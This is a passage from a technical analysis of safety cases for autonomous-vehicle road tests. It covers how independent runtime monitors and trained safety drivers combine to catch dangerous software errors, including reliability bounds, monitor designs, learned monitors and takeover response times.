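In the worked example, c is the actual number of crashes from missed errors divided by the number that multiplication predicts. In the table c is 4, but the test car is only as safe as a human driver when c is 1.5. A degree of dependence that makes little difference to the sensor argument would therefore be enough to make the test car more dangerous than a human driver.

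The weak point is the evidence for c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from how the sensors work. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite problem. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects and lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. These differences are a good reason to use different sensors, but they don't measure c. The developer can't find c by testing each system separately, because it depends on how often the systems fail together. Showing that joint failures happen less than once in a billion times takes about a billion examples, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

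Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the independence assumption on neural networks that classify simple images, such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting weights, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to save as much test data as independence would allow.

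These were preliminary experiments on toy problems, so we can't infer from them how strongly a monitor's failures correlate with a person's. But in the worked example, even a correlation of about 0.02 is enough to eliminate the margin, and a correlation of 0.10 raises the total from 3.5 crashes to 6.5.

A monitor that depends on the software it checks is especially unlikely to fail independently of it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compared several kinds of monitor for a vision system that helps aircraft to land. Monitors that used the internal workings of the vision model did well on normal images. They were less effective at catching the model's errors on corrupted images, because the corruption also affected the monitors. Using several kinds of monitor in sequence helped, but each extra monitor made the system less available.

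### A bound that does not need independent failures

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. It has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

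The method asks a different question about each system. For the complex one, it uses the probability f that it fails on a given occasion. For the simple one, it uses the probability q that it is not perfect, where "perfect" means that it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. The derivation has three steps:

1. Both systems have to fail for the reactor to be in danger. If the simple one is perfect, this cannot happen.
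2. If the simple one is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. The chance of a joint failure is therefore no greater than the chance that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. These two events are independent once f and q are known, so the chance is at most f × q.

The third step works because perfection is a fixed property of the design. A hard situation makes the complex system more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether the simple system contains a fault. The pessimistic assumption in the second step already covers any tendency of the two systems to fail together.

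In a test car, we can treat the software and the safety driver together as the complex system and the monitor as the simple one. Without a monitor, the software in the worked example makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles and the driver misses 10 per cent of them, which gives 100 crashes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is imperfect, the expected number of crashes from missed errors is at most one per million miles. The developer needs only the driver's miss rate on all dangerous errors, which is easier to measure than the rate on those that get past the monitor. The developer has to measure it with the monitor present, in case drivers pay less attention when they know it is there.

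The average crash rate is the same as for a monitor with a 1 per cent miss rate, but the risk is distributed differently. There is a 99 per cent chance that the monitor never misses an error, in which case the car has 2.5 crashes per million miles. There is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor has a fault. In the worst case, it then gives no protection and the car has 102.5 crashes per million miles, about 25 times the human benchmark. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases average 3.5. An authority might prefer to be told that the car is 99 per cent likely to be safer than a human driver, and to ask how quickly the developer would notice if it was not.

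In practice nobody knows f and q exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. An assessor who sees the complex system fail may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, and so doubt the simple system too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability k that some common fault defeats both systems. The bound becomes k + (1 − k) × f × q, which cannot fall below k however good the two systems are. With k at 1 in 100,000, f at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100, the chance of failure is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from k.

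In the worked example, k could be as high as about 1 in 2,000 dangerous errors, which is a far looser limit than a nuclear one. But a reactor's two shutdown systems have little in common, while a car's monitor may use the same sensors, maps or definition of danger as the software.

### Unneeded interventions

A shutdown system has a safe state to go to, but a moving car often does not. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the method to monitors that watch over a system while it operates, as in aircraft, and include false alarms:

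Rate of undetected failures ≤ failures from shared parts + (failure rate of the main system × probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures)

Rate of false alarms ≤ false alarms from shared parts + (false alarm rate of an imperfect monitor × probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding false alarms)

The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the loss from that kind of event. The monitor's requirement for avoiding false alarms can be much stricter than its requirement for detecting failures. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures is low enough to reduce risk greatly, because the main system rarely fails. The main system's reliability doesn't reduce the risk from false alarms, so if they cause large losses, the chance that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them may have to be as low as one in a million. This requirement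 can be relaxed to about 1 in 1,000 if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely give a false alarm.

In a test car, a false alarm that only sounds a warning does little harm, but one that triggers emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash. A monitor that brakes therefore needs much stronger evidence that its false alarms are rare than one that only alerts the driver.

### Could a monitor or a driver be perfect?

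A monitor that is perfect in this sense may still have bugs, as long as none of them leads to a critical failure. Littlewood and Rushby think that a very simple program, supported by a mathematical proof that a computer has checked, could plausibly have a chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A single failure during final testing disproves the claim that a monitor is perfect.

Monitoring a car is difficult because the monitor has to work out what is happening from its sensors. In 1997 the crew of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset after receiving readings of the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered implausible and taken as a sign of a faulty data connection. The monitor worked as specified, but the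 readings were correct and the reset made a dangerous situation worse.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the link between a sensor reading and the event it is meant to indicate should be described in terms of reliability, not perfection, because it holds better in some situations than in others. A monitor that checks a planned path for collisions could perform its checks perfectly and still approve a path through a pedestrian its sensors had not detected.

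It therefore makes sense to use the bound for misses caused by faults in the monitor's logic, and to put misses caused by its sensors in the original formula, with the driver's miss rate on those particular errors. If the sensors fail to show 0.5 per cent of the dangerous errors and the logic has a 0.1 per cent chance of being imperfect, most of the expected misses come from the sensors, and a better proof of the logic will hardly help. The problem is worse if the monitor shares its sensors with the experimental software, because a reading that causes the software to make an error will also cause the monitor to miss it.

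A safety driver cannot serve as the simple part of the system that might be perfect, because nobody can show that a person will never miss an error, and a person's performance varies from one moment to the next. The driver can still reduce the failure rate of the complex part.

### Nearly perfect

Another problem with claims of perfection is that testing barely supports them. A monitor that passes a million tests may be perfect, or it may fail once in a hundred million times. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means that the system's chance of failure each time it is needed is no greater than some very small number ε. For a reactor that needs an emergency shutdown about twice a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure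 over its lifetime.

If q is now the probability that the simple system is not quasi-perfect, the new bound is:

P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + (f × q)

The first part accounts for occasional failures of a quasi-perfect system, and the second part is unchanged. Setting ε to zero gives the original result.

The change makes test results more useful, but only when there are a great many of them. In one illustration, Zhao and colleagues set ε at one in a million and start from a weak belief that the system is perfect. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the chance that it is not quasi-perfect falls only from 78 to 74 per cent. After 10 million, it is about 0.01 per cent. Even a small doubt can keep the bound high, so the assessor has to be able to rule out the worst values of f and q to get a useful number. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that both are very low but can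 say nothing about the other 5 per cent, the bound on the average chance of failure is about 5 per cent.

A road test needs much less than this. In the worked example, the combined system may miss at most 1.5 of every 1,000 dangerous errors. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the monitor is quasi-perfect and the driver misses 10 per cent of all errors, an ε of 1 in 2,000 is just low enough. A monitor with imperfect sensors could conceivably meet this standard, but not perfection. If it caught every one of about 9,200 representative dangerous errors, that would show with 99 per cent confidence that its miss rate is no worse than 1 in 2,000.

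A perfect monitor never misses an error, whatever the experimental software does. A quasi-perfect monitor has a low miss rate for a particular mix of errors. Terrosi and colleagues found that more training of the software can change this mix, so errors that were representative of one version may not be representative of the next. A developer who relies on a quasi-perfect monitor therefore has to show that it still meets the standard for each new version.

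## What an independent monitor can and cannot guarantee

A monitor's guarantee is always conditional. Engineers can sometimes prove that a car will not cause a collision if its sensors are right, its brakes work as expected and other road users stay within certain limits, but they can't prove that these conditions hold on a particular street. In practice, a monitor's miss rate depends largely on how often one of these conditions fails when the driving software has also made a dangerous error.

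### How the Munich monitor checks a path

Stahl and colleagues state the conditions for their race-car monitor unusually clearly. To decide what it had to check, they listed everything the car interacts with, including the road, fixed objects, other road users and traffic rules, and considered what could go wrong in each case. This gave six requirements for a safe path:

1. The car has detected all the objects around it correctly.
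2. The path does not take the car into a fixed object or another road user.
3. The path matches the car's real position.
4. The tyres have enough grip for the path.
5. The car's steering, engine and brakes can follow it.
6. The path obeys the rules in force.

The monitor takes the first requirement for granted and checks the others.

Fixed objects are easy, because the monitor only has to look for an overlap with the path. Other drivers are harder, because they choose their own movements. A rule that kept the car clear of everything another driver could conceivably do would make overtaking impossible. The monitor therefore uses the safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. When the test car follows another car, the gap must satisfy:

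d + v_f² / (2a_f) − [v_r × ρ + ½ × a_acc × ρ² + (v_r + a_acc × ρ)² / (2a_r)] > 0

Here d is the gap, v_f is the speed of the car in front and v_r is the speed of the test car. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at a_f, while the test car accelerates at a_acc for its whole reaction time ρ and then brakes at a_r.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and the car in front can brake at 8 m/s². The test car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of half a second, then brakes at 6 m/s². The car in front stops in 12.1 metres. The test car covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 18.5 metres while braking, 25.7 in total. The monitor should therefore reject any path that brings the gap below 13.6 metres.

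For tyre grip, the monitor combines the acceleration along the path with the sideways acceleration in a bend. In a simple version for a level road, the car's mass cancels out:

√(a² + (v² / r)²) ≤ μ × g

Here a is the braking or acceleration, v the speed, r the radius of the bend, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h in a bend with a 40-metre radius, the car needs 4.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay on its line. On a dry road with a μ of 0.8, it can still brake at up to 6.2 m/s², so an emergency path that brakes at 6 m/s² passes. On a wet road with a μ of 0.5, only 0.9 m/s² is left for braking, so the same path fails.

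In the tests, the monitor had to raise the alarm while full braking could still prevent a collision, but not before the other vehicle came within braking distance. Between these limits either verdict counted as correct, which Stahl and colleagues admit was generous. The monitor passed all 32 scenarios and raised no alarm on the logged drives. Even if the 32 scenarios were a random sample of dangerous errors, passing them all would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the monitor misses fewer than about 9 per cent of such errors, whereas the earlier worked example required a miss rate of about 1 per cent.

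They also define "safe" to mean only that the car will not be the legal cause of an accident. In one scenario the gap to an overtaking car was too small for about a second, but the monitor rated this as safe because under the racing rules the car behind is at fault. The human benchmark counts all crashes, regardless of fault, so a car that is never at fault could still crash more often than a human driver, for instance by stopping where other drivers do not expect it.

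### Two other designs

The monitor has a larger role in the Stockholm design by Törngren and colleagues. A main channel handles normal driving, and a simpler second channel has its own sensors. One part of the second channel checks the main channel for critical errors and takes control if it finds one. Another part is a basic driving system that runs all the time, so it is ready to stop the car or steer it to the side of the road.

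The second channel applies two sets of rules. Some concern the state of the main software, such as reported faults or a difference between the path it planned and the path the car took. Others concern the traffic, such as driving too close to the car in front, and can reveal errors that the internal checks missed. If another driver does something dangerous, the main software should respond first, and the second channel takes over only if it doesn't. Törngren and colleagues had not built this system, and they found it difficult to write rules that would cover all the relevant hazards.

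*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) pairs a monitor with a safety driver in a remote control centre. The monitor calculates a zone around the car that grows with speed and follows the steering angle. If the lidar detects an obstacle in the zone, or a camera image is too blurred, the monitor triggers an emergency stop, and only the safety driver can release the car. In the planned use, a delivery vehicle stops where the road narrows, and the remote driver switches it to a slower mode with a smaller zone so it can get through.

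Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the system on a model car and on a full-size vehicle, which they drove towards a fixed obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the settings until the vehicle stopped at least a metre short. They left moving obstacles for later work. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs over six times as much room to brake as one at 20 km/h.

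| | Munich | Stockholm | Dependability cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Planned paths | State of the software, and the traffic | Obstacles near the car, camera sharpness |
| Source of its data | The car's perception software | Its own sensors, plus data from the main software | The car's lidar and cameras |
| Fallback | Last approved emergency path | A simple second driver | Emergency stop, then a remote driver |
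| Evidence | 32 scenarios and logged race-car data | Design only | Model car, and low-speed track tests |

### Wrong inputs

The following-distance check is only as reliable as its inputs. If perception reports the car in front at 50 km/h when it is really travelling at 40, the monitor calculates a safe gap of 13.6 metres when the true figure is 18. It would therefore approve a gap of 14 metres, which is too short.

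Many monitors share this weakness. A review by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it. Stahl and colleagues rely on radio messages between vehicles and their surroundings to supply correct data. That may work on a racetrack, but it would not cover pedestrians, who do not transmit their positions.

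A better option is to check perception against another sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that use lidar to check how software has divided up a camera image, or a second camera to find objects that the software missed in the first camera's image. They consider these checks very powerful for locating objects, but the checks are much less useful for identifying them. A lidar might show that the software has missed an object, but not whether it is a child or a bin.

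The monitor also needs correct information about the car. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes simulations of a learned controller with a monitor, known as a shield, that calculates braking distances. When the researchers changed the vehicle but not the shield, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes and high mass. Correcting the shield's settings eliminated the collisions. With weak brakes, the corrected shield also intervened more often because the car needed more room to stop.

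In the following-distance example, a test car that can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 6 needs a gap of 22.9 metres, but the monitor would approve 14 metres. At that distance, the test car would hit the stationary car in front at about 30 km/h in the worst case. A developer who adds heavy equipment to a test car therefore has to update the monitor, even if the driving software has not changed.

As a precaution, Stahl and colleagues suggest always underestimating the road's grip, but this makes the monitor reject safe paths. In the bend described above, a monitor that assumed a wet road on a dry day would reject the emergency path, and the car would have to take the bend more slowly or stop.

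### Hazards missing from the list

A monitor can check only for hazards its designers thought of. Stahl and colleagues say their systematic method helps find hazards but cannot guarantee a complete list. The dependability cage has only two safety requirements: the car must not hit fixed obstacles, and it must not drive without valid camera images. Even if the monitor enforced both perfectly, the car could still run a red light.

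Carmakers have a formal process for identifying hazards. Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, automatically convert the results of this process into a monitor, and have installed one in a Renault Mégane. One listed hazard is that the car fails to keep to the speed limit or its planned path. This is most serious on a single-lane road in heavy traffic and bad weather, with pedestrians trying to cross. The monitor prescribes a response for each combination of hazard and situation, such as stopping immediately or continuing in a restricted mode. The method makes engineers less likely to forget a hazard they have already identified, but it can't add anything the carmaker's analysis left out.

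Törngren and colleagues try to cover unlisted hazards with a general estimate of risk, which the car recalculates as it drives. If the estimated risk over the next few seconds exceeds a threshold, the car should perform a safety manoeuvre even if no specific rule applies. This helps only if the estimate is accurate in situations that nobody anticipated, and that accuracy is difficult to test.

Some errors are hard to express as a safety rule because they are harmless at first. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in simulated motorway driving, monitors that checked only the vehicle's immediate safety did not detect deliberately faulty high-level commands. For example, the software might keep the car in the wrong lane for its exit, which is safe until the car cuts across traffic at the last moment. A monitor might still block that final manoeuvre,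 but with less time and fewer options than if it had detected the fault earlier.

### A fallback that is really safe

A correct alarm prevents a crash only if the car has a safer option. The Munich monitor's emergency path comes from the same planner whose plan the monitor has just rejected, and the path is safe only while the situation stays within the limits the monitor assumes. Braking from 50 km/h at 6 m/s², the car takes 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop, and a cyclist may swerve into its way during that time.

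The path also ends with the car stopped, which is not always safe, so the Stockholm design includes a second driver that can move the car to the roadside. That driver needs its own perception and planning, and the more situations it can handle, the harder it is to keep simple enough to verify.

Ferreira and colleagues identify this as a general problem for systems that depend on learned perception, because it is hard to build a simple backup controller that works without that perception. The usual fallback is therefore emergency braking, which may be unsafe on a motorway, or handing control to a person, which can be hazardous when the car needs a fast reaction. They find that most studies of these monitors do not investigate what the car should do after the monitor raises the alarm.

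In the dependability cage approach, the remote driver has time to think because the car has already stopped. However, the driver sees the scene through the car's sensors, so a sensor fault can affect both the monitor and the driver. In one test scenario, leaves cover the front camera. The monitor correctly stops the car, but someone on site has to remove the leaves.

### What "independent" means

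When developers call a monitor independent, they may mean that it has its own code, its own sensors, or its own computer and power supply, or that a separate team developed it.

The Munich monitor has its own code and works with any planner, but it uses the same perception as the planner, so it is independent of planning errors but not of perception errors. The Stockholm monitor has its own sensors, which also make it independent of many perception errors. Both of its channels still use the same steering, brakes and power. Törngren and colleagues assume that these can tolerate most faults, but not some, such as a flat tyre. In their plan, while the car is driving, neither channel detects faults that affect both channels, so engineers have to prevent those faults during design.

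The dependability cage has separate checks for obstacles and camera quality, and it detects obstacles without relying on the driving software. It still needs the car's sensors, and the remote driver also needs a working data link.

Complete separation would also rule out some checks. The second channel in Stockholm can compare the car's planned path with its actual one only because the main software shares its plan. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue that the limited performance of simple monitors has become a major bottleneck. Designers normally forbid such monitors to use the outputs of the learned software they check, but Bansal and colleagues derive formal conditions under which monitors can use those outputs and keep their safety guarantee.

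The monitor's independence depends on how it uses the data it shares with the software. If it adds the software's detected objects to its own list, a software mistake may cause a needless stop but can't hide an obstacle the monitor has found itself. If the software can remove objects from the list, the same mistake could make both miss a pedestrian. A safety case should therefore identify which errors the monitor is independent of, and which shared parts could make both fail together.

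### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* defines its three measures by comparing the monitored car with the same car without a monitor, and with an ideal car whose perception makes no mistakes:

Safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

Residual hazard = average of (safety with ideal perception − safety with the monitor)

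Availability cost = average of (progress without the monitor − progress with it)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the software on its own. In the earlier example, the software made 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles, the monitor missed 10 of them, and false interventions caused 0.5 crashes. Without a safety driver, and leaving aside crashes from other causes, the residual hazard is 10.5 crashes per million miles and the safety gain is 989.5. The 500 false interventions would also reduce availability, because each one slows or stops the car.

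Guérin and colleagues, who proposed these measures, showed that the result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. They simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars and disturbed the camera images with smoke, rain, sun flare and other effects. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Judged on how well it caught object-detection errors, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard, with an availability cost of only 6.5 per cent.

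The same monitor did much worse when judged by crashes. Without it, the car hit the pedestrian in about 15 per cent of the 53 runs, and the monitor prevented only half of these crashes. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80 per cent. The reduction was this large partly because each run ended as soon as the car braked, whereas a real car could drive on after a false alarm. But the simulated car stopped instantly, which made the monitor look more effective than it would be on the road.

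Aniculaesei and colleagues faced a trade-off between missed obstacles and needless stops on their test track, where they had to filter out stray lidar points to keep their vehicle from stopping for no reason. They acknowledged that one of their methods did not always reliably separate the ground from relevant objects. A filter that removes stray points might also remove a thin or low obstacle, so the developer should measure missed obstacles again after every adjustment that reduces needless stops.

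### How better driving can weaken the monitor

Terrosi and colleagues found that further training of the driving software can make its monitor less effective. They compared five versions of their driving software, a neural network, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The monitor was a conventional program without machine learning. It tracked objects with a lidar that the network did not use, estimated their relative speed, and applied the emergency brake when an object was within braking distance.

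The test used a trip from each of 150 places in the simulated town. Each trip was repeated at four levels of traffic, with four random variations at each level, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Every version of the network drove all of them, first without the monitor and then in a replay with it. The monitor could brake only in the last 2 seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm would have slowed the car and might have kept it from meeting the same hazard.

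The next table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest without a monitor. The crash figures are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor: version 2 | Version 5 | Monitor's miss rate: version 2 | Version 5 | Crashes with monitor: version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 24% | 43% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 27% | 46% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
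| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 25% | 40% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 26% | 40% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

Version 5 was clearly a better driver than version 2 on its own, but with the monitor it crashed more often at every level of traffic. The difference was largest with twice the vehicles, where version 5 had 26 per cent fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor but 18 per cent more with it. As in the earlier example of ordinary and hard errors, a larger share of version 5's remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

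A developer who measured the monitor's miss rate with version 2 and applied it to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 per cent too low.

The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the same pattern at all four levels. Training did not make the monitored car worse overall. In normal traffic, its crash rate fell from 0.228 per kilometre with version 1 to 0.125 with version 5. The problem arose between versions 2 and 5, after the car had already become much safer.

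The simulated car was also far worse than anything a company would put on a road. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that the same numbers, or even the same effect, will be common in real cars. Their result shows that anyone making a safety case cannot just assume the effect is absent.

False alarms were recorded but did not affect the car. With version 5, the monitor gave a false alarm in 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of safe time steps, depending on traffic. At ten steps per second, that is about one every 12 to 20 seconds if evenly spread. Some of these were early warnings of a real crash, because any alarm more than 2 seconds before a crash counted as false. Still, a car that braked each time would be undriveable, and making the monitor less sensitive would probably raise its miss rate.

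### Monitors that learn

Recent research has tried to overcome the limits of simple rules by training the monitor too. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built a monitor for Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It reads the messages between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules, and estimates whether the car will crash within 3 seconds. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on a motorway where other cars cut in and at an intersection where the test car has no protected right of way. Apollo worked from simulated sensor data, so its usual perception errors could occur.

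They compared their monitor with time to collision, the safe distances defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and SelfOracle, a learned monitor that looks for unusual camera images. They adjusted each monitor to raise a false alarm in about 5 or 1 per cent of safe frames, then measured how many dangerous frames it flagged.

| Monitor | Motorway, 5% false alarms | Motorway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
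|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 32% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 8% | 53% | 24% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 47% | 18% | 76% | 54% |

The learned monitor did best in every column, but these figures are far from a miss rate of 1 per cent. A monitor doesn't have to flag every dangerous frame to prevent a crash, so the share of crashes it warned of is more informative. At the stricter setting, Cheng and colleagues found that it failed to give three warnings in a row before 67 per cent of the motorway crashes and 17 per cent of those at the intersection.

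If the monitor wrongly flags even 1 per cent of safe frames, it gives a false warning every 5 seconds on average, because the published counts imply about 20 frames a second. Requiring several warnings in a row removes some false alarms but makes the monitor miss more crashes. With the looser setting, it detected 72 per cent of intersection crashes when it needed ten warnings in a row.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the safe-distance rule, which the Munich monitor also uses. The rule is meant to keep the car out of situations where a crash could become unavoidable, and most such situations end without one. But the test counted a warning as false unless a crash followed within 3 seconds. The poor results are evidence against using the rule to predict crashes from imperfect perception, but not against using it to keep a safe distance.

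The learned monitor also has very little independence, since all its information comes from the software it checks. At the intersection, with the looser setting, it scored 64.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. A version that used only the perception module's output scored 63.2, and one that used only the control commands scored 51.3. Most of the useful information apparently came from the perception module. If that module misses a pedestrian, the monitor may have little to indicate that anything is wrong.

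*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a more independent monitor, which predicts when an object detector has missed a person. It uses a separate model, trained broadly on images, to look for a mismatch with the detector's internal signals, so it can reveal a failure even when those signals look normal. But the separate model may have blind spots of its own, and it is far too complex for the kind of proof that makes a simple monitor attractive.

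SelfOracle looks for unusual inputs, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that unusual images are not always dangerous and that software also makes mistakes on familiar ones. They recommend judging a monitor by whether it detects the software's actual errors. They also cite research in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

Cheng and colleagues improved their monitor by searching for simulated drives that it judged wrongly and training it on them. They then tested it on crashes that the original version had failed to detect at the stricter setting. At the looser setting, the retrained monitor flagged 40 per cent of the dangerous frames in these drives on the motorway, up from 25 per cent, and 47 per cent at the intersection, up from 35 per cent. But each round of training produces a new monitor, which may have lost some abilities while gaining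 others. A monitor that needs regular retraining cannot stay the same while the software changes, so the developer has to retest both.

A learned monitor could still be useful as an extra warning for the safety driver, alongside a simpler monitor that can brake. At the stricter setting, it missed some crashes, and its warnings of the others came about 2 seconds ahead on average. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 seconds to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly. The warning may give a driver who is already watching the hazard enough time to steer away or slow down before impact, but probably not one who first has to work out what is wrong.

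## What a trained safety driver can and cannot guarantee

A safety driver has to stay attentive for hours while little goes wrong, then act correctly within a second or two when something does. Koopman and Osyk's three conditions for a credible safety case cover both demands: an alert driver, an adequate response and failures that a person can supervise. Researchers have measured response times in detail but know much less about what may matter more, how a trained driver's attention changes as the software improves.

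### The steps of a takeover

To correct an error, the driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. These steps overlap, and most experiments time only the whole sequence, so we can't add up separate figures for each step.

An alarm makes it much easier for a safety driver to notice the need to take over. NHTSA tested prototype cars on closed tracks and found that the most effective takeover alerts did not rely on a visual signal alone.

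When no alarm sounds, even an attentive safety driver is at a disadvantage. A person driving by hand brakes on seeing a stopped van, but a safety driver has to wait to find out whether the software will brake. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h, software that brakes at 3 m/s² has to start 32 metres from the van. If it fails to brake, and the driver needs half a second to be sure and another 0.83 seconds to take control, the car covers 18.5 metres and has less than 14 left. Stopping at 6 m/s² takes 16 metres, so the car hits the van at about 19 km/h. If the software normally brakes more gently, from 48 metres, the driver still has room to stop. A developer can therefore make some errors easier to correct by having the software brake early.

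Understanding the situation takes longest for a driver who has not been watching the road. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands* divides this understanding into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending them and projecting what will happen next, and cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds. A safety driver who is watching the road already understands most of the situation, which is their main advantage over an ordinary user of an automated car.

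Drivers take longer to decide what to do in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), included in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond to an alarm in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The alarm was the same, so they probably spent the extra time understanding the scene and choosing a response. In another experiment in the review, by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers responded in 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds to take over and 2.9 seconds when they had 7. Tight deadlines tend to produce quick but poor takeovers, so a fast response doesn't show that the driver responded correctly.

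The danger often grows for a moment after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The typical conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted more than five seconds. Most of these cases were far from a crash, but a similar delay would be a problem in an emergency, because brakes take time to slow a car.

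For these reasons, the studies in Liang's review recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds' notice. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in 5 seconds. The learned monitor that Cheng and colleagues tested gave about 2 seconds' warning. Many of the recommendations are for distracted drivers at motorway speeds, and a safety driver may need less notice, but the monitor's warning is well below even the shortest recommendation.

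### From ordinary drivers to trained ones

In most takeover experiments, the participants are often reading, talking or watching a video, so they respond more slowly than a safety driver who is watching the road in a road test. But an alarm prompts them to act, which makes them faster than a safety driver who has to notice an error without one.

Many experiments are also too short for drivers to become bored. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster, and those with more spare mental capacity generally handled the manoeuvre better. Both findings favour a trained driver with no other task. However, the alarm sounded within a minute of the start of each session, so the experiment could not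 show how aware drivers remain after an uneventful hour.

Test drivers in real cars have taken over faster than participants in experiments. Liang's review calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, compared with 2.72 seconds across published studies. Training may explain some of this difference, but so may the real cars, the roads and the way companies define the end of a takeover. Dixit and colleagues note that the response time of 0.83 seconds in California is almost identical to the 0.82 seconds another study found for braking in test vehicles. This suggests that the safety drivers responded to an alarm about as quickly as a person driving by hand brakes.

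Wang and Zhou's drivers had no special training, but their task was closer to a safety driver's. They had to watch the road, and they often intervened without a request from the car. In the largest group of safety-critical cases that the researchers reviewed, the car was rapidly approaching another vehicle. In about 30 per cent of that group, the other vehicle was visible on video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The drivers still took over, so people can catch perception errors that the car does not flag. However, the dataset does not show how often people miss these errors, because it contains only takeovers.

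Response times also depend on the hazard. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared a moving pedestrian with a stationary crash scene in a simulator. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian, and the type of hazard made more difference than whether the driver was also holding a conversation or doing a memory task. A developer who tests a safety driver only with stopped vehicles may therefore underestimate the miss rate for pedestrians.

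### Why better software can be harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk divide the software's development into five regions, according to how often it fails:

1. The software fails dangerously every few seconds. The driver should end the test, and nobody should run such a car on public roads.
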